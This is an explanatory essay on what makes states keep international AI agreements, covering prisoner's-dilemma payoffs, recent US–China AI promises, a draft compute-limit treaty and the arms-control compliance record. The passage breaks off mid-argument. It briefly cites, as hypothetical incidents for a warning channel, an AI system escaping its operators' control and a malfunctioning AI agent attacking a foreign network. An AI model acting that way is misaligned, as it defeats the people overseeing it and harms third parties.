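# What makes states keep international AI agreements: fear of risk, reciprocity, verification and national honour compared

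## What would an AI agreement ask of states, and what has been agreed so far?

An arms control agreement is a legal or political commitment between states to limit the making, testing, holding or use of a weapon or military technology. Since the 1920s, governments have made such agreements on battleships, poison gas, germ weapons, nuclear missiles and other weapons. An AI agreement is the same kind of commitment applied to artificial intelligence, in which states promise to limit how they develop or use it, or at least to report on it. An AI treaty is an AI agreement that is legally binding. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no AI treaty with each other. Between 2024 and late 2026, they exchanged a few short promises to talk, to warn each other of accidents, and to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions.

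### The bargain and the temptation to break it

Suppose two rival states can each hold back from a dangerous line of AI development or press ahead with it. Each would rather both held back than both pressed ahead, since a race costs money, adds danger and may leave neither in front. But each would most like to press ahead while the other holds back, and would least like to hold back alone. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma and usually assign it four payoffs: 5 for the state that presses ahead alone (T, the temptation), 3 for each state when both hold back (R, the reward), 1 for each when both press ahead (P, the punishment) and 0 for the state that holds back alone (S, the sucker's payoff).

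| A's payoff, then B's | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A advances** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Take A's side of the table. If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by advancing. So A does better by advancing whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A promise made beforehand changes none of these numbers. Inside a country a court could change them, by fining whoever broke the contract, but no world government can do that to Washington or Beijing. (In a single round only the order T > R > P > S matters. When the same two states expect to meet again and again, the sizes of the numbers matter too.)

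Governments don't publish their payoffs, and it is an open question whether AI fits this dilemma exactly. Still, American and Chinese leaders have talked as if they felt both sides of it. The security scholar Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which describes the temptation payoff. She also finds that both governments worry about AI's security risks, above all where it might enter into decisions about nuclear weapons. Ten days after that remark, Trump told Xi Jinping that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action*, 2026).

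A state might keep such a bargain for four reasons, each of which affects the table differently. Fear of a shared danger lowers the 5, because a government that believes the technology endangers it whoever builds it has less to gain by building it first. Reciprocity weighs one 5 today against many 3s later, since a state that expects its rival to answer a breach in kind stands to lose all later gains from the bargain. Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence about compliance, removes the secrecy that a cheat needs to collect the 5. Concern for reputation and national honour adds a loss that the table omits. Other states trust a promise-breaker less, and a government may want to live up to its own standards and be treated as an equal even where no later gain depends on it.

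### Treaties, pledges and warnings

How much work those reasons have to do depends on what the states have promised.

A binding treaty creates duties under international law. States usually ratify it at home, and they can leave lawfully through its exit clause. An AI treaty could forbid training any model with more than a set amount of computation ("training compute") and require governments to register their AI chips and admit inspectors.

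In a political pledge, leaders state what their countries will or won't do, but they take on no legal duty. An AI pledge might rule out letting a machine launch an attack on its own. Breaking a pledge embarrasses the leaders and may provoke retaliation. In November 2026, Vladimir Putin said the joint declaration he had signed up to with Trump and Xi set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

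A warning arrangement requires each side to tell the other about certain events, but forbids nothing. One side might report, for instance, that an AI system has escaped its operators' control, or that a malfunctioning AI agent attacked a foreign network without a government order. Lonergan classes such arrangements as confidence-building measures, which she defines as voluntary, non-binding steps to reduce opacity and ease communication between rivals, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. She does not consider them arms control, because they don't restrain either side's AI development or change the balance of power.

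The legal form of an agreement is a poor guide to how much it demands, as the first binding international treaty on AI shows. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. China took no part in the drafting. The convention obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess risks, and to give people remedies when an AI system violates their rights. It sets no limit on how powerful a model anyone may build. National defence lies outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Parties report to one another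 on what they have done, but there are no inspections of data centres. The convention is legally binding, but it does not resolve the dilemma in the table because it exempts the activities in which rivals would most want to cheat.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

The American and Chinese promises come closer to the military core of the problem, and they are much thinner as documents.

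| Promise | Who announced it | Public text | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima: humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi, after meeting | One sentence in the White House's summary | No |
| May 2026, Beijing: a government dialogue on AI | China; Washington made no parallel statement at the time | Announcements only | Only that meetings take place |
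| September 2026, Washington: a channel for reporting AI incidents | The White House | One sentence in a fact sheet | It can see the alerts it receives, not those the other side withholds |
| November 2026, Shenzhen: humans take part in military decisions that use AI | The US treasury secretary, on television | None | No |

The first of these grew out of talks that the two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold. Delegations met in Geneva six months later, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest apart from the nuclear statement. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published on the website Geopolitechs, suggests that Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to support the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington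 treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

The nuclear statement affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It does not mention AI in early warning, intelligence analysis or the advice that reaches a president, any of which could shape a decision that a human formally makes. Neither side could easily catch the other breaking the commitment, because satellite images can be used to count missile silos but don't show command procedures.

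The Geneva channel did not continue after the Biden administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because both governments had sent generalist diplomats and security officials who lacked the technical capacity to test advanced models and had no authority over them. More than two years then passed without an official dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology.

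Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China listed it among the summit's formal outcomes, but the United States published nothing equivalent. Asia Society takes this as a sign that Washington was not yet ready institutionally, and it sees a gap between expertise and authority on both sides. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more testing expertise than any other part of the American government but cannot control the release of any model, and Beijing has no evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority. If that is right, even two sincere leaders would struggle to turn a dialogue into commitments that anyone could carry out. Asia Society expects a layered set of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures to emerge over one to two years, rather than a single arms control treaty.

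The first result came in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's visit to the White House, and American officials proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that touch national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". After the summit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, in a further sentence quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. It should not be confused with "superintelligence" in the older sense of a machine far more capable than people.)

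In the Chinese summary of the same meeting, Xi says that the two sides can continue their dialogue on AI and exchange views on its risks and benefits. That last phrase also appears in the American fact sheet, which suggests that diplomats had agreed on the wording together. The Chinese summary doesn't mention the incident channel, so the public evidence for it comes only from the American side. The omission needn't mean that China rejected the channel, and Bessent said in November that both sides had agreed to set it up, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

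It is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* when the fact sheet came out. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a threshold, a government that doesn't report an accident can always say it was too small to count, and its rival would learn about the accident only from another source.

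The newest promise is the vaguest, though it reaches furthest into military affairs. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several of his descriptions of the agreement, which don't match. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover every target that a drone's software picks out, while the second would cover only the launch of a major operation and would permit a great deal of autonomous fighting after that. In either version, the human "involved" might be a commander weighing the evidence or an officer pressing a button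 every few seconds.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

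The two sides published no text of their AI understanding, although they had an occasion to do so. On the same day and in the same city, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. The declaration reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and it promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI. Perhaps the AI understanding came too late for the drafters to include, or perhaps the two sides could not have agreed on the wording.

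Bessent said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead. Three days before the summit, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. A promise that doesn't limit this competition may still be worth having, since it could prevent a war that neither side wants. But it is a weak test of whether states would keep a more demanding one, because neither side gives up much by complying. Complying would arguably become harder if machines came to fight much faster than people can decide, because keeping a human in the chain would then be a real military disadvantage, and the temptation to drop the human would grow with it. The next opportunity for a more definite commitment is the Trump–Xi meeting due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

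### What a demanding agreement would look like

These promises fall far short of limiting the technology itself, as a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, would do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, with the aim of having every other country join.

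The central limit is on training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The draft sets two thresholds:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must train under monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers are free to proceed.

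These limits are low. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, both several times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train another at that scale. Because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation, the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. States would also have to locate the world's AI chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new production, though whether this is practical is a large question in its own right. Enforcement would range from sanctions to disrupting forbidden projects.

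The agreement would demand so much of states partly because of the risk that one state holds back alone, shown in the bottom-left and top-right corners of the payoff table. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The demands also reflect their belief that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and their argument that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

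A government that shared this belief would be little tempted by the 5. One that thought the danger was near zero would think it was being asked to give up useful technology for nothing. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their agreement: lost benefits from AI, losses to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and the risk that monitoring leaks secrets. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, so the thresholds are a cautious guess, and that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen support this last point. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he opposed strong regulations to "control and suppress SI" and would not allow them.

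## Do states usually keep arms control agreements, and what does the record prove?

International lawyers tend to believe that states keep most of their promises. Louis Henkin, an American scholar of international law, wrote that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". If he was right, the drafters of an AI agreement could expect compliance and concentrate on the exceptions. A good record may show that promises change what governments do, but it may also show that governments mostly promise what they were going to do anyway. In that case, the record is a poor guide to whether states would keep an agreement as demanding as the one that Scher and colleagues drafted.

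### The case for expecting compliance

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), by two American lawyers who had served in government, is the best-known defence of the first explanation. Chayes and Chayes argue that nobody could prove Henkin's claim. There is no clear way, for example, to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The rival claim, that rulers break their word whenever keeping it would hurt them, is no easier to test, because an observer can always find some interest that a government's choice served. Chayes and Chayes therefore treat both claims as starting assumptions. They adopt the optimistic one because it is more useful to people who want to improve compliance, and they give reasons for thinking it plausible.

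One reason states keep arms control agreements is that reconsidering them takes time and attention. A foreign ministry can't review every treaty every month to see whether it still serves the country's interests, so officials follow the existing rule until something has clearly changed. Bureaucratic routine also encourages compliance. Once a government has adopted a treaty, its terms become part of regulations and standing procedures, and an official who wants to break them has to persuade colleagues who would rather follow them.

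Consent matters too, because international law binds a state only to what it has accepted, and governments work hard to settle what they will accept. Before an American arms control proposal reaches the other side, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and others have usually fought over it and reached a version that most of them can accept. Chayes and Chayes add that officials feel a duty to keep treaties. Their best evidence is the great care that governments put into drafting, which would make little sense if nobody expected the words to be binding.

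Chayes and Chayes think that states rarely cheat deliberately and that vague wording explains many apparent breaches. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required certain radars to be on the edge of the national territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States let it pass. The next one, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States also tested limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos, despite a promise not to hide such sites from Soviet satellites.

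Other governments fail to comply because they lack the means. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy large numbers of nuclear weapons and then collapsed, leaving successor states that might not have had the money or skill to destroy them. Some treaties also call for social and economic changes that take years, and events during that time can prevent a government from complying even if it meant to.

This diagnosis leads to mild remedies: clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Punishment is a low priority because sanctions are expensive and hard to organise, and their effect is doubtful.

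Chayes and Chayes themselves observe that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, so incapacity is no excuse for breaking a simple ban on something that only governments do. It could be a real excuse for exceeding a cap on training compute, since companies do much of the training and a government would have to find and control them, much as it must control power stations and drivers to meet a pollution target. The argument from routine also has a gap. It applies to treaties that many offices know about and help to run, but a small group can start a secret weapons programme without having to persuade the treaty lawyers.

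### Easy promises and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement is rare, but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They call Chayes and Chayes and like-minded scholars the "managerial school" because they see a breach as a problem to manage more than an offence to punish. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom use a story about school orchestras to explain the school's mistake.

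A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and at fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make very few, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she hasn't checked what they played. An orchestra that rehearses less will avoid embarrassing itself by choosing easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky, and a count of mistakes won't show this.

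Governments seldom spend years negotiating treaties they expect the parties to break. A high rate of compliance might therefore mean that states will keep any agreement without enforcement, or that they only sign agreements that need none. The treaties in the sample are there because somebody expected them to hold, which social scientists call a selection problem.

Downs and colleagues propose judging how demanding a treaty is by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states change course from the policies they would otherwise have followed. Nobody can observe what a government would have done, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend beforehand. By this measure, the main American–Soviet nuclear agreements compare roughly as follows.

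| Agreement | Main limit | Distance from existing plans |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), 1972 | Freeze on launchers for land-based long-range missiles | Small: the United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun |
| SALT II, 1979 | Fewer launchers and bombers | Small: the total number of nuclear weapons could still grow by 50–70% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No intermediate- or shorter-range missiles | Large |
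| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | About 30% fewer missiles and bombers, 40% fewer warheads | Large |

By the same measure, Biden and Xi's promise in Lima to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is about as shallow as a commitment can be, since neither government had announced any plan to do otherwise. A ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be very deep, so even perfect compliance with the Lima promise would be almost no evidence about whether states would keep such a ban.

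The INF Treaty and START seem to count against the theory of Downs and colleagues, because the parties made deep cuts without any formal means of punishing violations. They reply that comparing Soviet behaviour before and after the treaties is misleading, because the political system that had been building the missiles was disappearing. Nobody, they write, would measure what NATO achieved by comparing Germany's behaviour during the war with its behaviour afterwards. This reply fits START better than the INF Treaty, which Moscow signed in 1987. It had destroyed the missiles by the middle of 1991, while the Soviet Union still existed. Mikhail Gorbachev may already have changed what the Soviet government wanted, but if a sceptic can explain any deep agreement that holds by a change in what a government wants, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

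Downs and colleagues' better evidence comes from the Washington Naval Treaty, a deep agreement that states broke. The main naval powers signed it in 1922 to limit their warships. Downs and colleagues report that scholars regard it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20% larger than their governments had announced. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, which makes it hard to say how far Japan broke its promise not to fortify its Pacific islands. But neither a misread clause nor an inability to build smaller ships explains the oversized cruisers.

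Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. Between 1954 and 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then changed the rule to require tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. The managerial school credits openness, since an inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its owner of about $20,000 a day. Both changes came at the same time, so the case can't show which mattered more. It does suggest that openness works best when somebody is prepared to act on what it reveals. Downs and colleagues use a model of tariff cuts to argue that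 the need for punishment grows with the depth of the agreement.

### Do treaties change behaviour or sort states?

Political scientists have tried to settle the matter with statistics. They can't assign treaties to countries at random, the way doctors assign drugs and placebos to patients, so they have to estimate how a country that signed would have behaved if it hadn't.

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as paying a foreign supplier. In a prominent 2000 study, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other countries to impose such restrictions, and she argued that a government that broke the promise would lose credibility with markets. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined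 the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Non-signatories had restrictions in 76% of the yearly observations and signatories in only 26%, which at first sight suggests that the treaty has a strong effect.

The timing weakens that reading. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before they signed. They already behaved like signatories in those years, even after von Stein allowed for their economic circumstances. The IMF had urged countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

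Von Stein then built a model to account for causes that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's real commitment to open markets. Its three linked equations cover whether a country signs, whether a signatory imposes restrictions, and whether a non-signatory does. The unexplained part of the first equation may be correlated with those of the other two. For signatories the correlation was about –0.53, which means the hidden factors that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. After she removed their influence, the promise itself lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the simpler method had attributed to the treaty.

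Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They agreed that selection bias is a real problem, but objected that a treaty can attract states that would have complied anyway and still restrain others, so evidence of selection doesn't rule out restraint. They also argued that von Stein's method rests on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed. That is a fair objection to any model of unobserved factors, but the fall in restrictions before signing appears in the raw data and doesn't depend on the model.

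The most studied arms control agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons and accept international inspection. Its record looks excellent. In its first fifty years, only North Korea withdrew, and no country managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

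The orchestra problem also applies to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that some members never wanted the bomb and joined gladly, since membership brought help with nuclear technology. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, and inspectors and the threat of sanctions then stood in their way. In other cases, one government may have joined and a later one regretted it. The treaty only needs to restrain the reluctant members, who have every reason to pretend to be willing.

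The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, based on its circumstances. They then paired similar observations in which one country was a member and the other was not, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The yearly probability was 6.65% for non-members, almost six times the 1.14% for members.

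CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far. But matching can only balance what researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants the bomb hides the evidence. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Of thirteen earlier studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. So the NPT probably did hold some countries back. But it has inspectors, and some governments have been willing to back it with sanctions or force, so its success can't show what a promise without inspections or enforcement would achieve.

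The broadest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), is less encouraging. It pools 224 studies from many fields, including security. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, and enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve the others. This favours Downs and colleagues, but the review attributes the successes mainly to socialisation and norms, which is closer to Chayes and Chayes. It also counts finance among the successes, although von Stein's example of a treaty that mostly selects states already likely to comply is a financial one.

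Part of the difficulty is that scholars disagree about why states join treaties. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, finds five rival explanations in the literature: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits reserved for members, and domestic politics. He thinks several causes may operate at once. Researchers can't fully correct for states' reasons for joining if they don't know what those reasons are.

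### Promises without oversight

Many arms control agreements give the parties no means of checking one another. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses an Uppsala University database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the strongest level, an independent body checks what states do. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. At the third, parties can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth level, with no oversight at all, is the largest and contains nearly 40% of the agreements. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

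These are quick results from a two-day research event, and the categories are rough. For example, Wan and colleagues list SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although each side monitored SALT with its own satellites. Agreements without an oversight clause may also still be monitored. Even so, the 40% figure gives reason to doubt that states insist on verification before they promise anything. They might leave it out because no state is tempted to cheat, or because at least one is tempted and prefers not to be inspected. States signed both the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention without routine inspection, and the first treaty illustrates the first reason and the second treaty the other.

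The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Nobody inspects satellites before launch to check compliance. The ban has held for almost sixty years, but this is weak evidence of trust because the superpowers gave up little. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at intervals, and it is harder to control and aim than the silo-based missiles both superpowers already had. The treaty left them free to send warheads through space on the way to a target, to run military satellites, and to put conventional weapons in orbit. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, this was an easy agreement to keep.

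The temptation to put nuclear weapons in orbit may now be growing. According to New Paradigms Forum's *On Nuclear Testing and Outer Space Security*, American officials have warned since 2024 that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to station in orbit and use against satellites, and the head of US Space Command has said that the Russians are thinking about deploying one. Such a weapon in orbit would plainly breach the treaty, but it could threaten many satellites at once, which a missile in a silo does less well. Russia denies any such plan, but in April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban. The American evidence is mostly secret, and the warnings are about a weapon in development, not a breach of the ban. If Russia wants such a weapon and still doesn't deploy it, that will be better evidence of the treaty's strength than the decades in which nobody wanted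 one. But Russia might hold back for another reason, since a nuclear explosion in orbit would endanger its own satellites too.

Meanwhile the United States is planning weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Golden Dome, the missile defence system that Trump ordered in January 2025, is to include interceptors in orbit. Raju (2026) notes in *Space security governance* that these would be the first weapons a state has openly deployed there. Trump has committed $175 billion to the system, and independent estimates of its cost range from $161 billion to $542 billion. China and Russia have condemned the plan. But the 1967 treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, which few generals wanted, and doesn't ban non-nuclear interceptors like these, so the United States can pursue them without breaking its word.

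### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep germs and toxins for use as weapons, and to destroy any they already have or convert them to peaceful purposes. The convention created no inspectorate. It required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in 1969. Compliance would have required the Soviet Union to close a military programme that its leaders valued, but they signed the convention and expanded the programme instead.

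Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974, after signing the convention and before it took effect. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, put its workforce at about 30,000, and estimates for the whole programme, including the military laboratories, reach about 60,000. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Alibek said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to mobilise. Many of these details come from defectors, and Russia has never let outsiders into its main military sites to check them.

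The programme came to light slowly. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In a January 1984 report to Congress, the American government accused Moscow of violating the convention (US State Department, 2025). Much stronger evidence arrived in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the programme's existence in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken the convention for the whole of its membership. Alibek left for the United States later that year.

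None of the innocent explanations that Chayes and Chayes favour accounts for the Soviet programme. The central rule was clear enough, refraining from making anthrax bombs takes no special skill, and the expansion began before conditions had time to change. They count on routine to keep governments honest, but here it presumably helped to keep the programme going, since Biopreparat had its own budget, staff and production plans. Their article, published in spring 1993, about a year after Yeltsin's admission, states that all the alleged Soviet violations of arms control treaties were open to dispute, except for the radar at Krasnoyarsk. Anyone who infers good behaviour from a shortage of proven violations risks the same mistake, because the best-hidden breaches are not counted.

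The case also fits poorly with the simple selection argument. If states sign only what they expect to keep, the Soviet Union should have stayed out of the germ weapons convention. Von Stein's work suggests why it didn't. A treaty can screen out states that intend to cheat only if joining is harder for them than for honest states. Article VIII sorted countries well because the IMF generally kept a country out until it had lifted its restrictions. The germ weapons convention required no proof from states before they joined and no inspections afterwards, so a cheat could join as easily as an honest state and enjoy the same good reputation.

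Soviet officials also justified their programme on the grounds that the Americans had a secret one, and some of them seem to have believed this. Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues took Nixon's renunciation for a trick. He changed his mind only after he visited American facilities in December 1991 and found no sign of a programme. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, double agents working for the FBI fed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. It is hard to know how much this mattered, since the belief was also very convenient for people whose careers depended on the work. But the convention gave a state that complied no way to prove it, so even sincere doubt in Moscow could have lasted for decades.

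The US State Department believes the breach never ended. It says Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and has kept developing it. It points to the renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons, and to Russian laws that make it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. Russia denies having biological weapons. The State Department publishes little of its underlying evidence, and the renovation could also be for defence against disease. The convention still has no inspectors, who might be able to narrow the disagreement.

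Its members spent more than six years trying to fix this by negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Wan and colleagues blame "major powers" in general, and several governments did try to weaken the text, but the American rejection ended the talks. American officials argued that inspectors would seldom catch a cheat, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, while the visits could expose the secrets of companies and of US biological defence work. Members still exchange declarations each year, but nobody verifies them, and Russia's entry on its biological defence research has consistently been "nothing new to declare".

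## When does fear of a shared danger hold states to an agreement?

Fear that a technology could cause harm whoever builds it gives every state a reason to slow down. The harm might be an accident, a war started by mistake or, in the case of AI, a system escaping its operators' control. But a government that fears what a rival would do with the technology has a reason to build it first. General alarm about a weapon is therefore a poor guide to whether states will keep a promise to limit it. Even fear of the technology itself may not be enough to make states hold back. The Soviet germ weapons programme continued after its anthrax had killed people in Sverdlovsk.

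### How much fear is enough

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back, and one of them is thinking of cheating. Let G be what it would gain, q the amount by which its cheating would raise the probability of a disaster that hits both sides, and D its own loss in that disaster. Cheating is worth G − qD, so if the other state is holding back, the best reply is to hold back too whenever q is greater than G/D.

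With G = 10 and D = 200, the threshold is 10/200, or 0.05. A government that puts q at 0.10 expects to lose 20 and gain 10 by cheating, so it keeps the agreement. A government that puts q at 0.02 expects a loss of 4 and a gain of 10, so it cheats. If these are the two parties, the agreement fails even though their average estimate, 0.06, is above the threshold, because each government acts on its own estimate. The more frightened government can foresee this, so it has little reason to sign an agreement that would leave it holding back alone.

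The more a government stands to gain from a lead in AI, the greater the risk it will accept. If the lead were worth 100 instead of 10, the government would have to put the added risk of disaster above 50% before fear alone held it back. Daley (2026) raises this problem in *Proving the Negative*, even for a modest agreement in which each side only warns the other about large training runs. He thinks such a deal is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a large lead could become permanent, the state in front would have no incentive to take part. This is a problem for the hope that warnings about superintelligence will produce restraint, because a machine powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would also be extremely valuable if it worked as intended.

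### Why frightened states may race anyway

Now suppose both governments put q at 0.10, so each would keep a bargain that it expected the other to keep. They may still race. Once a rival is racing, the danger exists whatever the frightened state does, and joining in may add only a little to it. Say that a second racer raises the chance of disaster from 0.10 to 0.13, and that a state left behind loses 10 on top of its expected loss from the disaster. The payoffs are then:

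| A's payoff, then B's | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −30, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −30 | −26, −26 |

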